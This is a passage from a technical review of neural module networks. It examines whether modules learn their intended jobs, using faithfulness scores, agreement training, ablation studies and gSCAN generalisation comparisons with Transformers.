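The comparison suggests that a module's neighbours can determine whether it learns its job. *Find* was the same in all three networks, but its F1 score rose from 0.12 with Layer-count to 0.31 with either of the simpler counters.

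Like the word modules of Kuo and colleagues, Layer-count receives features weighted by a map from below. But LXMERT mixes information from the sentence into the features of every box, so those features alone may be enough for Layer-count to detect that the sentence is about dogs. The grid features in the gSCAN network contain no words, so the module above "circle" could not detect from them alone that the command asks for a circle. This makes it harder for one module in that network to take over another's work completely.

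### Words that carry their neighbours' meaning

LXMERT also mixes information between words. The vector for "car" in "red car" may contain information about redness, so a *find* module that receives only this vector can still learn to find red cars, leaving nothing for *filter* to do. In an example about llamas, *find* selected none of the animals in the picture. Subramanian and colleagues presume that the word "eating" elsewhere in the sentence had influenced *find*, so that it was in effect searching for llamas that were eating, and the picture had none.

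Their remedy is to blank out every word except those assigned to the module before LXMERT computes the vectors. With the words isolated this way, the network selected the llamas correctly. Overall, its faithfulness score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, while its accuracy fell from 69.6 to 67.3 per cent. Recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 but precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29, so the modules found more of the right objects, but a larger share of the objects they selected were wrong.

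Word modules on gSCAN avoid this problem because a word module does not receive a vector for its word. The Comp modules of Liu and colleagues are much more prone to it because they average the vectors of all the words below them in the tree.

### Labels for module outputs

The most direct remedy is to train a module on the outputs it should produce. For photographs, Subramanian and colleagues did this with a separate data set, GQA, which has simple questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and known object positions. They labelled a detector box positive if its overlap score with a correct box was above 0.75 and negative if it was below 0.25. They trained *find* and *filter* on these labels first, then trained on NLVR2 using only the final answers. Faithfulness rose from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy. Combining this pretraining with isolated words gave the best score, 0.47.

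That network answered 2.5 percentage points fewer sentences correctly than the one with Layer-count. To check whether the difference in faithfulness was due to chance, the researchers randomly swapped the two networks' scores, example by example, and repeated this 100,000 times. Fewer than one trial in a thousand produced a difference as large as the real one. The score for *find* rose from 0.12 to 0.52, but the score for *relocate* fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

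On DROP, the labels came from heuristic rules that identify which numbers and dates in the passage go with an event. These labels cover only the two modules that find numbers and dates.

| Network | Answer score (F1) | Error in module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with some correct layouts | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| The same, with labels for module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
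| Trained without correct layouts, with a shortcut module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| Trained without correct layouts or a shortcut module | 60.8 | 6.9 |

With the labels, the error fell from 11.2 to 6.5 and the answers got no worse. The error also fell for modules without labels of their own, from 13.7 to 7.6 for *find* and from 16.9 to 10.7 for *filter*. This is presumably because a module that must output the right number needs the right event from the module below.

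Better faithfulness came with lower accuracy for isolated words and for the move away from Layer-count, but pretraining on photographs did not lower accuracy, and the labels on DROP coincided with slightly better answers. Lyu and colleagues' summary, that better faithfulness reduces accuracy, is therefore too general. They suggest taking supervision further by training modules separately on artificial tasks and fixing their weights before they join the full network, so that the final training could no longer change what a module does.

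### Shortcut modules and missing modules

The shortcut module in the table, *extract-answer*, predicts the answer directly from the passage and the question. It can handle questions that no combination of the other modules covers. But whenever the layout consists of this module alone, the others get no training, and the shared text model learns to do the reasoning internally, where it can't be observed. Removing the module lowered the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but also lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. The recurrent network in the 2015 system of Andreas and colleagues provided a similar way to bypass the modules, although it worked together with them on every question.

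A missing module should also do harm, because the remaining modules have to do its work. For a question about the longest touchdown, *find* normally selects all the touchdowns and *find-max-num* chooses the longest. Without *find-max-num*, the layout is just find[touchdown], and training pushes *find* to return only the longest touchdown. In one passage, a network without sorting modules missed a two-yard touchdown run that *find* should have included.

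The overall figures support this argument less well than Subramanian and colleagues say. They write that faithfulness deteriorates significantly to 8.4 without the sorting and comparison modules. That is worse than the network with labelled outputs, which scores 6.5, but better than the network without labels, which scores 11.2. If the reduced network had no labels either, removing the modules made the remaining ones more faithful on average. The argument is plausible and the touchdown example fits it, but the overall figures don't settle whether it is correct.

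Correct layouts did not guarantee correct modules either. The network trained on some correct layouts without output labels had the highest error in the table, higher than both networks trained on no correct layouts.

### Making questions agree

Labels for module outputs are expensive, or available only for some modules, as with the rules for numbers and dates. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) does without them by comparing a module's outputs on related questions. For example, "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both require the network to find the field goals. If *find* gives different results for two such questions about the same passage, at least one result must be wrong, even if there is no label to show which.

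They therefore reward agreement. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the weights that *find* puts on the passage for the two questions, training also maximises

$$-\big(\text{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) + \text{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1)\big)$$

which is 0 when the weights are identical and falls as they diverge. Gupta and colleagues found some pairs in the data, wrote others from templates and generated the rest with a language model. A typical template turns "Who kicked the longest field goal?" into "What were the field goals?". The new question needs no answer, since only its *find* step counts.

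A later study reused the 2020 DROP annotations to score the modules. The modules' error fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and the answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5. Most modules improved greatly, although the small error for *project* rose from 0.9 to 1.4. The 46.3 is not comparable with the earlier 11.2, because the two studies used different selections of questions and partly different modules.

A smaller experiment shows what went wrong earlier. It used only questions about the longest item, the shortest item and the number of items, and varied which of these questions appeared in the pairs.

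| Questions in the pairs | Answer score, longest and shortest | Answer score, counting | Error in module outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Longest and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Without pairs, the network answered most questions about the longest or shortest field goal correctly, but its *find* module returned only that field goal. The text model had already done the comparison internally, which left the sorting module nothing to sort. The network did worse on counting questions because they require *find* to return all the field goals being counted.

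Pairing "longest" with "counting" hardly helped. *Find* could meet the agreement requirement by returning the longest field goal for the constructed question too. This no longer works with all three types, since the longest and shortest field goals are usually different, and the obvious way to agree is to return all the field goals. Agreement can therefore replace labels, but only if the pairs rule out the wrong ways to agree.

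### Limits of the scores

Some low scores may be due to too few examples rather than to one module taking over another's work. On NLVR2, find[dogs] had an average score of 0.71 in the most faithful network, compared with 0.29 for "barbell", 0.22 for "roll of toilet paper" and 0.05 for "safety pin". Dogs are common in the photographs and safety pins are rare.

Object size also affects the scores. The objects that *relocate* should return cover 7 per cent of the image on average, compared with 19 per cent for *find*. Small boxes are harder to draw accurately, and even the best possible score for *relocate* is only 0.75. Water, grass and ground have no clear edges, so a module can pick out the grass correctly and still fail to match the annotator's box.

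All the scores also depend on the detector. The overall upper bound is 0.89 because no module can select an object if the detector draws no suitable box around it. When a module selects a detector box that overlaps a hand-drawn box slightly too little, the selection counts as an error. Subramanian and colleagues therefore rescored the networks without penalising such near misses, and they also tried two other ways of averaging.

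| Way of scoring | Layer-count | Most faithful network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| The same, near misses not penalised | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over single uses of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The network with isolated words and pretrained modules leads every time, by 0.16 to 0.37. Rankings of individual modules are less stable. For *relocate*, Layer-count is ahead when scores are averaged over examples but behind when the boxes are pooled. Layer-count's modules did badly in the pooled figures, with only about 7 per cent of the boxes they selected being right.

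The researchers derived the layouts automatically from crowdworkers' breakdowns of the sentences, and some layouts contain unnecessary steps. The layout for "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended" finds the brown dog, moves to its tongue and then needlessly relates the tongue back to the dog. A module's correct output is not obvious when its step has no purpose.

Such a test would be easier in some respects for a word-module network on gSCAN. The program that generates a grid places the objects, so the cells that contain circles are known without annotators or a detector. However, the test would have to drop the threshold of 0.5, because two circles cannot both get more than 0.5 in a softmax map. The word "hesitantly" would still have no obvious correct map.

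### Later measures

Evidence that names and learned meanings can differ now extends well beyond module networks. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review what they call reasoning shortcuts in models that combine neural networks with logical rules. One example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its "red light" detector may respond to pedestrians as well, and the car will still stop whenever it should. Asked why it stopped for a pedestrian, it would report a red light. Accuracy alone cannot reveal this, Marconato and colleagues stress, and people tend to assume that a symbol means what its name says. (Why training on final answers permits such shortcuts is a matter for the next section.)

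The survey *Explain Before You Answer* (2025) found that benchmarks for visual reasoning still rarely evaluate intermediate steps. Most existing measures are for models that write out their reasoning in words or draw intermediate images, and their definitions of faithfulness differ. In *Journey Before Destination* (2025), a step is faithful if it describes the image accurately, so this measure, like the module scores, tests correctness. The method separates statements about the image from logical inferences and uses existing vision-language models to judge the statements, so it needs no hand-drawn boxes.

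Other measures also check whether the model uses what it has found. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, count a model as well grounded only if it identifies the objects relevant to a question and relies on them to answer. *See2Think* (2026) has separate scores for whether an intermediate image is accurate and whether the later reasoning uses it. Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, both check each step against the image and change the visual evidence, and argue that neither method is enough alone.

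Results from *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) support separating the accuracy of a module's output from how much other modules use it. After four models were trained on written explanations, the share of their explanations that fitted the image rose from 61.5 to 79.3 per cent on average, but their sensitivity to changes in the visual evidence behind those explanations fell from 75.1 to 65.7 per cent. The models described the image better but depended less on what they described. Similarly, a module with labelled outputs could in principle produce near-perfect boxes that the modules above it hardly use.

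## Why separate modules need not specialise

A network is structurally separated when its parts have many connections within them and few between them, or when they can exchange only a narrow kind of message. A part is functionally specialised to the degree that it does one job that the others do not. The designer of a parse-structured network builds in the separation, but the specialisation has to come from training, which usually rewards only the final answer.

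### Two ways to find black dogs

Take the phrase "two black dogs", with the layout count(filter[black](find[dogs])), and a photograph of two black dogs and a brown one. *Find* should return all three dogs and *filter* should keep two of them. But *find* might already return only the black dogs, and *filter* might pass on whatever it receives. If $D$ is the set of dogs in an image, $B$ the set of black things and $S$ whatever *filter* receives, the two divisions of labour are

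$$\text{intended:}\quad \text{find} = D, \qquad \text{filter}(S) = S \cap B$$

$$\text{shifted:}\quad \text{find} = D \cap B, \qquad \text{filter}(S) = S$$

Both give $D \cap B$ for every photograph. End-task supervision measures only the error in the answer, which is the same in both cases, so more photographs with the same phrase would not distinguish them, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Subramanian and colleagues similarly write that the correct count gives the modules below it only "minimal feedback". A network could also learn a mixture in which both modules check the colour.

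The sentence "All the dogs are black" is more informative because its layout also counts the output of *find* directly, so the shifted division produces a wrong answer. Training can then correct *find*, unless the counting module compensates for the mistake, as Layer-count could.

### What narrows the choice

Sentences that use "dogs" without "black" also help. The table shows the counts for the same photograph, assuming the filter for "brown" works as intended.

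| Phrase | Correct count | *Find* returns all dogs | *Find* returns only black dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black dogs" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "dogs" | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| "brown dogs" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This evidence is valid only if *find* does the same thing in all three rows. If the vector for "dogs" also contains information about the neighbouring words, *find* can return the black dogs for the first phrase, all the dogs for the second and the brown dog for the third. Every count would still be correct, and testing more sentences of these kinds would not reveal the problem. Subramanian and colleagues prevent this by blanking out the other words. Blanking does not help if the training sentences always describe dogs as black, because *find* can then learn "black dogs" as the meaning of "dogs" without ever receiving the word "black".

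The uses also have to be varied enough. If the training sentences mention black dogs and brown dogs but never just "dogs", *find* only has to be right about black and brown things. It could miss every white dog or return white cats, since both colour filters would remove them anyway.

### What a word module can know about other words

Kuo and colleagues build a network from a command's semantic parse. In the network for "Walk to the yellow circle", the "circle" module is the leaf. It receives nothing from "yellow", which is above it in the tree, and the grid features contain no words. At the first time step, the module must therefore produce the same map for "the yellow circle", "the red circle" and "the circle" on the same grid. If the training commands use "circle" with many colours, and sometimes with none, marking all the circles is the obvious solution.

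After the first step, the guarantee is weaker. An agent on its way to the yellow circle changes position, and the "circle" module receives the new grid and has a memory of earlier ones. It could learn to lower the weight on circles that the agent is moving away from. The word "yellow" would then affect the "circle" leaf through the agent's movements, although no connection leads from the "yellow" module to the "circle" module. Kuo and colleagues do not report whether this happens, but the possibility is a reason to judge the meaning of a leaf's word by the leaf's first map.

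The tree structure does less to keep higher modules specialised. The "yellow" module, for example, receives the map from the noun module below it, so it could respond differently to circles and squares.

With a dependency parse, a separate "circle" module handles "pull the red circle". Plain uses such as "pull the circle" do not train that module, even though they are the best evidence against a shifted division of labour.

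Training data can leave other mistakes uncorrected whatever the parse. If nearly every circle in the commands is yellow, a "circle" module that looks for yellow circles will seldom cause an error, so training will do little to correct it. Condition C of gSCAN, where red squares are never the target in training, leaves a similar gap. A "square" module that ignores red squares would lead the agent to the right object in every training command, and may even make training easier by removing a distraction. The error would appear only in test commands whose target is a red square.

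### Two modules and two digits

In word-module networks, it is hard to separate the effect of the wiring from the effect of the data. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied the effect of wiring in a much simpler network of two recurrent modules. In the basic version, each module receives a picture of one handwritten digit. If both digits are even or both are odd, the network has to name one of them, and otherwise it has to name the other. The task seems ideal for specialisation because each module can recognise its own digit without help and needs only one bit from the other module, namely whether the other digit is odd or even.

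The modules are densely connected inside, and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections links them. Béna and Goodman measure structural modularity with a standard quantity, $Q$, which compares the connections inside modules with what a random arrangement would give. For their networks,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

$Q$ is 0 when all the connections between the modules exist and 0.5 when none do. Each module has 25 neurons, so there are 625 possible connections in each direction. Keeping about 70 of them gives a $Q$ of 0.4, and keeping one gives 0.498.

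They measure specialisation in three ways:

- *Probing.* They freeze the trained network and train a new one to name a digit from the state of a single module.
- *Ablation.* They train a new network to name the digits from both modules' states, then blank out one module and measure how much worse it does.
- *Correlation.* They keep one digit the same, vary the other, and check how similar a module's states remain.

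Each method gives a score for the link between module $m$ and digit $k$, which they rescale so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. From these rescaled scores $\bar{M}(m,k)$ they calculate

$$F^m = \bar{M}(m,0) - \bar{M}(m,1), \qquad F = \frac{|F^0 - F^1|}{2}$$

where the digits and the modules both have the numbers 0 and 1. For example, if each module scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.5 on the other, then $F^0$ is 0.4, $F^1$ is −0.4 and the overall specialisation $F$ is 0.4. If both modules recognise both digits perfectly, $F$ is 0. Probing and ablation both rely on a newly trained reader, so neither establishes that the original network uses the information.

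All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and rose sharply only when $Q$ was near its maximum. A module that could have sent a single bit evidently sent much more when it had the connections to do so.

Other versions of the network gave different results. Modules that fed a shared output layer specialised more, and under less extreme limits on their connections. When each module had its own output and the more confident output was used as the answer, one module often supplied most of the answers and learned both digits. Béna and Goodman concede that this could count as another kind of specialisation, which their measures miss. When both modules received both pictures, specialisation was lower and depended mainly on module size, appearing when a module was too small to recognise both digits. If the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialise,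 because recognising one digit already provided much information about the other.

Specialisation also varied while a network processed a single pair of digits. In networks with many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as the modules started to communicate. The leaf that learns about "yellow" from the agent's movements would be a similar case, except that the information reaches it through a slower channel.

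Word-module networks have some of the features that worked against specialisation here. Every module receives the whole grid, and a map of 36 numbers can carry far more than one bit. But their messages go in only one direction, and each module has to work in many combinations. Béna and Goodman did not study such recombination, so their results do not predict how far word modules will specialise, though they are a good reason not to infer specialisation from wiring.

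### What the data must separate

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied the question mathematically in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, using artificial data modelled on gSCAN. A simple case has eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour. The input gives each of these three features as +1 or −1 and marks the object's position, which is different for each object. The output contains left and right turns, which depend only on the features, and a memorised routine unique to the object.

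A network could calculate the turns from the features or from the positions, and both methods fit the training data. Only the method that uses features works for objects that were not in training. Three well-chosen examples are enough to learn how the features determine the turns, whereas learning from the positions requires all eight. Three examples drawn at random are enough 57 per cent of the time, and four are enough 91 per cent of the time.

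Jarvis and colleagues used linear networks, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs even though the signal passes through a hidden layer. For these networks they could calculate the whole course of training. The correlations in the data break down into modes, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. The strength of a mode after training time $t$ is

$$\pi(t) = \frac{\lambda/\delta}{1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{\lambda}{\delta \pi_0}\right) e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}}$$

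Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly input and output are linked in the data, $\delta$ measures how much the input varies along the mode, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The mode's strength starts at $\pi_0$ and approaches $\lambda/\delta$, faster when $\lambda$ is larger.

What matters is which inputs and outputs share a mode, because training strengthens the whole mode at once. Jarvis and colleagues compare three designs:

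| Design | What the turns depend on after training |
|---|---|
| One undivided network | Features and positions |
| Separate hidden layers for turns and routines, both with all the inputs | Features and positions |
| One module from features to turns, another from positions to routines | Features only |

They prove that an undivided network never learns a purely feature-based rule from any data set in their family. The second design is a partial improvement, because the features no longer affect the memorised routines, but the positions still affect the turns. Only the third design is fully systematic in their sense. Grouping even some of the object-specific outputs with the turns removes the benefit.

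With eight objects that each have one position marker of strength 1, the formulas imply that an undivided network trained on all eight takes 8/9 of each turn signal from the features and 1/9 from the position. The theorem's standard is strict enough to count this as a failure, although the features clearly dominate. The theorem therefore rules out perfect specialisation in such a network but does not show that the imperfection will do much harm.

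Jarvis and colleagues also trained non-linear networks on images of three digits side by side. The networks had to name each digit separately and identify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories. When a single network did both tasks, its digit answers generalised poorly. When the image filters were split evenly between the tasks, the digit answers were nearly perfect on new images. This supports the idea that unrelated outputs interfere with each other, but both halves received the whole image, so the experiment did not test the separation of inputs.

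The theory requires that the only consistent correlation in a module's training data be the one the module should learn. Jarvis and colleagues imagine a module for "red" whose training images often contain a Ferrari logo. The logo predicts red, so the module may learn to detect the logo and then be of little use for finding a red ball.

Word modules do not meet this condition through their wiring, because the grid features give every module the shape, colour and size of each object. The commands and grids have to break the unwanted correlations by varying these properties. gSCAN does this for circles, which can be targets in any colour, but by design it does not do this for squares in condition C.

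### Disabling part of a network

If neither the wiring nor the answers guarantee specialisation, an experimenter can look for it by damaging the network. Neuroscientists have long looked for specialisation in the brain by studying patients with brain injuries. Their strongest evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse.

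Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied this kind of test to agents that move around small grids, looking for a goal or a key. The networks had no modules to begin with. The researchers assigned each neuron a position, penalised long connections during training, and periodically moved neurons to shorten important connections. A program then grouped the neurons into modules by their connections and how closely their activity was correlated.

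Replacing all of a module's parameters with −50 disabled it. In a three-dimensional grid, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In a flat grid with keys, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. The modules were less distinct in a network trained with a weaker penalty. Disabling one module there reduced up and down moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent.

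They also reversed the sign of a module's parameters. Before any change, up and down moves in the flat grid ended in 37 successes for every failure. With the module disabled, there were 9 successes for every failure. With its signs reversed, there were 103 failures for every success. The agent was now moving the wrong way, which suggests the module's signal contains information about direction.

Disabling a module shows that the network needs it for certain moves, but the module may not specialise in them. If it includes the last connections to "up" and "down", large negative weights there would suppress those moves whatever the rest of the module computed. Success rates also fell when distinct modules first appeared, by 11 to 13 per cent in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8 per cent in the key task. Soligo and colleagues call their demonstration preliminary and suggest that changing a module's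 activity might reveal more than changing its parameters.

### Functions that share neurons

Specialised functions can also exist in a network whose neurons are not specialised. Suppose one neuron's activity is $a + b$ and another's is $a - b$, where one task needs $a$ and the other needs $b$. Deleting either neuron harms both tasks. But removing the activity they share, $a$, leaves $b$ and $-b$, which harms only the task that needs $a$.

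Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for such directions systematically. They multiply a network's state $h$ by a matrix $Q$ (unrelated to the earlier $Q$) and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

Training adjusts $Q$ so that $z_A$ contains enough information for task A and $z_B$ enough for task B, while $z_{\text{res}}$ holds the rest. To test the result, the researchers set $z_A$ to zero at every time step, convert the state back and measure how well the network does both tasks. They then do the same with $z_B$.

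$Q$ is limited to one of three operations: sorting neurons into groups, rotating the whole space, or applying a more general invertible linear transformation. An index of double dissociation rises when each removal harms its own task and falls when it harms the other. The table gives the index for recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks, with two kinds of neuron that respond differently to their input. The two tasks compared were responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

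| What the experimenter removes | Softplus neurons | Tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network's individual neurons show no specialisation, yet the experimenters could disrupt each task selectively. Structural separation is therefore not necessary for functional specialisation, nor is it sufficient. The method requires researchers to specify which two functions to look for. Because a flexible search can find accidental patterns, Saha and colleagues measured the effects on data they had not used to find $Q$.

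The evidence is weaker for models of images and language. The abstract describes the separation of content from style, and of grammar from meaning, as a result of removal. In the experiments on these models, however, Saha and colleagues checked whether items close together in one subspace shared the right property, such as artistic style. They propose testing behaviour after removal as a next step.

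The same method could test the module that "small" and "large" share. An experimenter might find a direction in its 20-number state that matters for one word but not the other, even if each individual number matters for both.

### What damage leaves open

The effect of removing *filter* from the black-dog layout depends on what replaces it. If the experimenter blanks its output, the count is zero under both divisions of labour. If the experimenter instead passes its input through unchanged, the count rises from two to three under the intended division but stays at two under the shifted one. Passing the input through can therefore reveal that *find* has taken over the filtering, whereas blanking the output only confirms that the signal passes through *filter*.

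A module may also have a function even if disrupting it does not impair performance. For example, if an experimenter replaces the map from "circle" with a uniform one for the command "Walk to the yellow circle", the agent may still reach the target when the grid has only one yellow object, because "yellow" alone identifies it. Similarly, if *find* and *filter* both check the colour, removing the check from only one of them may make no difference. Béna and Goodman point to studies in which damaging one part at a time led to wrong conclusions about its function, and note that the problem extends to double dissociations.

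Even a clear effect does not identify what a module represents. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the example of a cash register to separate three questions: what a system computes, how it represents the information, and which parts perform the computation. The register adds, but it might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals. Breaking a part may stop it from adding whatever the numeral system, so the failure shows that the part is necessary but not which system the register uses.

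In the same way, if the count rises to three when *filter* lets everything through, the module must have been removing the brown dog. It may have removed the dog because it was brown or because it was the only one lying down. To find out which, the experimenter has to leave *filter* in place and test it on a black dog lying down and a brown dog standing up.

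## What good performance shows about the modules

Testing a network on new commands is much easier than disabling a module or reading its maps, which requires access to the inside of the network. When a network handles new combinations of known words, people readily infer that each module has learned its word's meaning. An agent that walks to "the yellow square" without ever having encountered those words together does seem to have learned "yellow" and "square" separately. People also infer from a failed command that a module has not learned its word.

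*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour, which a test can measure, from the systematic representations that may produce it. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because the mind represents both with the same parts. Their argument was about representations, but most tests in machine learning measure only behaviour. Vegner and colleagues point out that success on a test is weak evidence of systematic representations if there is an easier way to pass without them. Failure is ambiguous too, because one module may have learned its task well and a later one may spoil the result.

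The gSCAN test with yellow squares is also fairly mild, because "yellow" and "square" both occupy familiar positions in "the yellow square". Handling new combinations of words in familiar sentence positions is called weak systematicity, the lowest level in a scheme that Vegner and colleagues take from Hadley (1994).

### Scores with three parses

Kuo and colleagues trained a version of their word-module network for each type of parse. The table gives the percentage of gSCAN commands that each version carried out exactly, with the standard deviation over three runs.

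| Condition | Constituency | Dependency | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, random | 96.2 ± 1.7 | 96.9 ± 1.9 | 96.7 ± 0.6 |
| B, yellow squares | 80.8 ± 7.3 | 58.4 ± 18.3 | 94.9 ± 1.3 |
| C, red squares | 40.3 ± 7.6 | 64.2 ± 6.0 | 67.7 ± 10.8 |
| D, novel direction | 3.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.4 | 11.5 ± 8.2 |
| E, relative size | 53.0 ± 15.2 | 28.3 ± 16.1 | 76.8 ± 2.3 |
| F, object weight | 97.3 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 1.8 | 98.7 ± 0.1 |
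| H, adverb to verb | 20.8 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 21.0 ± 1.4 |

The three versions are equally good at ordinary commands, but in condition B the semantic version scores 94.9 per cent and the dependency version 58.4. These scores partly measure how well a module handles an unfamiliar map from another module, and the module that has to do this differs between the two networks. In the dependency version, "yellow" is a leaf and only has to mark yellow things, while the "square" module above it has to combine that map with its own knowledge of squares. In the semantic version, "yellow" receives the map from "square" and narrows it. The lower score therefore does not establish that the dependency version's "yellow" module has learned its word less well.

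Kuo and colleagues suggest that semantic parses work better because they are more stable, since sentences with similar meanings can look very different. They also propose, as an "admittedly tenuous" implication, that such agents could help linguists choose between theories of sentence structure. But only the semantic parser was built from the grammar behind the test commands, so its advantage could come from this match. A fairer comparison would use commands from outside that grammar. The other two parses don't rank consistently, since the dependency version does better on red squares and worse on yellow ones.

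The word-module network's clearest lead over other models is on long action sequences. After training on sequences of up to 15 actions, the semantic version carried out 89 per cent of commands requiring 16 actions, 85 per cent of those requiring 17 and 54 per cent of those requiring 18 or more. The conventional network of Ruis and colleagues carried out 19 per cent, 2 per cent and less than 1 per cent. But the word-module agent observes the grid again after every action, while the conventional network produces the whole sequence from the starting grid. These extra observations could account for much of the lead, regardless of what the word modules have learned.

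### The same test without word modules

In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested a Transformer, the general-purpose type of network behind most current language models. This network uses no parse and has no module for any word. One stream processes the command, another processes the grid, and each attends to the other. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) modified this Transformer in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, mainly by letting each stream process its own input before the two exchange information. They also trained a version that received the target's cell as part of the command.

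| Condition | Word modules, semantic parse | Transformer of Qiu and colleagues | Transformer of Sikarwar and colleagues | The same, with the target's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, yellow squares | 94.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| C, red squares | 67.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100 |
| D, novel direction | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| E, relative size | 76.8 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| G, adverb from one example | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
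| H, adverb to verb | 21.0 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 23.4 |

A network evidently doesn't need a "yellow" module to find yellow squares. This result removes one argument that Kuo and colleagues' "yellow" module has learned its word, namely that only a network with separate word meanings could do so well. It doesn't show that the module has failed to learn the word.

The Transformer's score on ordinary commands is even weaker evidence of what it has learned. When Qiu and colleagues removed the attention between the two streams, the score fell only from 99.95 to 96.7 per cent in condition A, but from 99.9 to 31.4 per cent in condition B. The full Transformer also needed a lot of data, although gSCAN has a tiny vocabulary. Its scores in most conditions dropped significantly when it trained on less than about 40 per cent of the roughly 360,000 examples.

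Comparable gSCAN scores from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Several papers from 2025 use the older, text-only SCAN instead. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that Transformers trained directly on SCAN solve the ordinary test but still fail on longer commands and new templates. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) used a modified SCAN and found that success depends on the entropy of the training data, a measure of how evenly the examples are spread over the possibilities. An even spread could partly make up for a narrower range of examples. The same design can therefore score well or badly depending on the data, so it is risky to credit a good score to the modules.

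### How a Transformer picks out the target

Sikarwar and colleagues used a probe to find out where their Transformer went wrong on ReaSCAN, the later benchmark with longer commands. They froze the part of the network that processes the command and the grid, and trained a single linear layer to name the target's cell from that part's final state. The probe was right for 78.5 per cent of the test commands on average, and it also missed 88 per cent of the commands that the full network got wrong. When the network received the target's cell, it carried out 99.9 per cent of the commands, so its difficulty on ReaSCAN was finding the target.

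A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, but the overlap in errors and the experiment with the target's cell make this less of a worry here. Vegner and colleagues describe a Transformer, trained by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), that did have this problem. A probe could read the hidden variables of the task from the Transformer, but it failed on new combinations because it didn't use those variables there.

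Sikarwar and colleagues explain a much smaller network completely. Its task is only to find the object that a command such as "red cylinder" describes. The network has one attention layer with one head, meaning a single set of attention weights, and it was always right, including on held-out combinations of colour and shape. It chooses the cell with the highest score, which is approximately

$$L_i \approx 2 + \sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{i,j}\, s_j$$

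Here $i$ is a grid cell, $C$ contains the two words of the command, $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from cell $i$ to word $j$, and $s_j$ is the amount that word $j$ contributes. The product is large when the object in the cell matches the word and small when it does not. A red cylinder gets two large terms, a blue cylinder or a red circle gets one, and a green square gets none. The 2 is the same for every occupied cell, so it does not affect which object scores highest.

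The researchers read this procedure off the network's weights, then built a simplified version by hand that was also right every time. The weights are the evidence that "red" has a clear function in this network, even though it has no module of its own. The perfect score alone is not enough to show this, because a network that worked in some other way could also have achieved it.

### Failures that say little about a word

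Conditions D, G and H are hard for every network in the table, and seem to involve actions more than finding objects. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) calls them tests of productive generalisation, in contrast to B, C, E and F, where the difficulty is interpreting the grid.

Qiu and colleagues compared the agent's final position with the target's. In condition H, where the agent has to pull while spinning, the positions matched in 88 per cent of cases, although only 22 per cent of the action sequences were right. For the rare adverb in condition G, the positions matched in 98 per cent of cases, but no sequence was right. Sikarwar and colleagues object that this comparison is unreliable, because an agent that pushes or pulls an object may rightly end up somewhere else. Their own experiment avoids this problem and gives much the same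 result. When the network received the target's cell, its scores in D, G and H hardly changed. Its scores in the other conditions were already close to 100 per cent without it, so the figures don't support their claim that finding the target is the main challenge in most gSCAN conditions.

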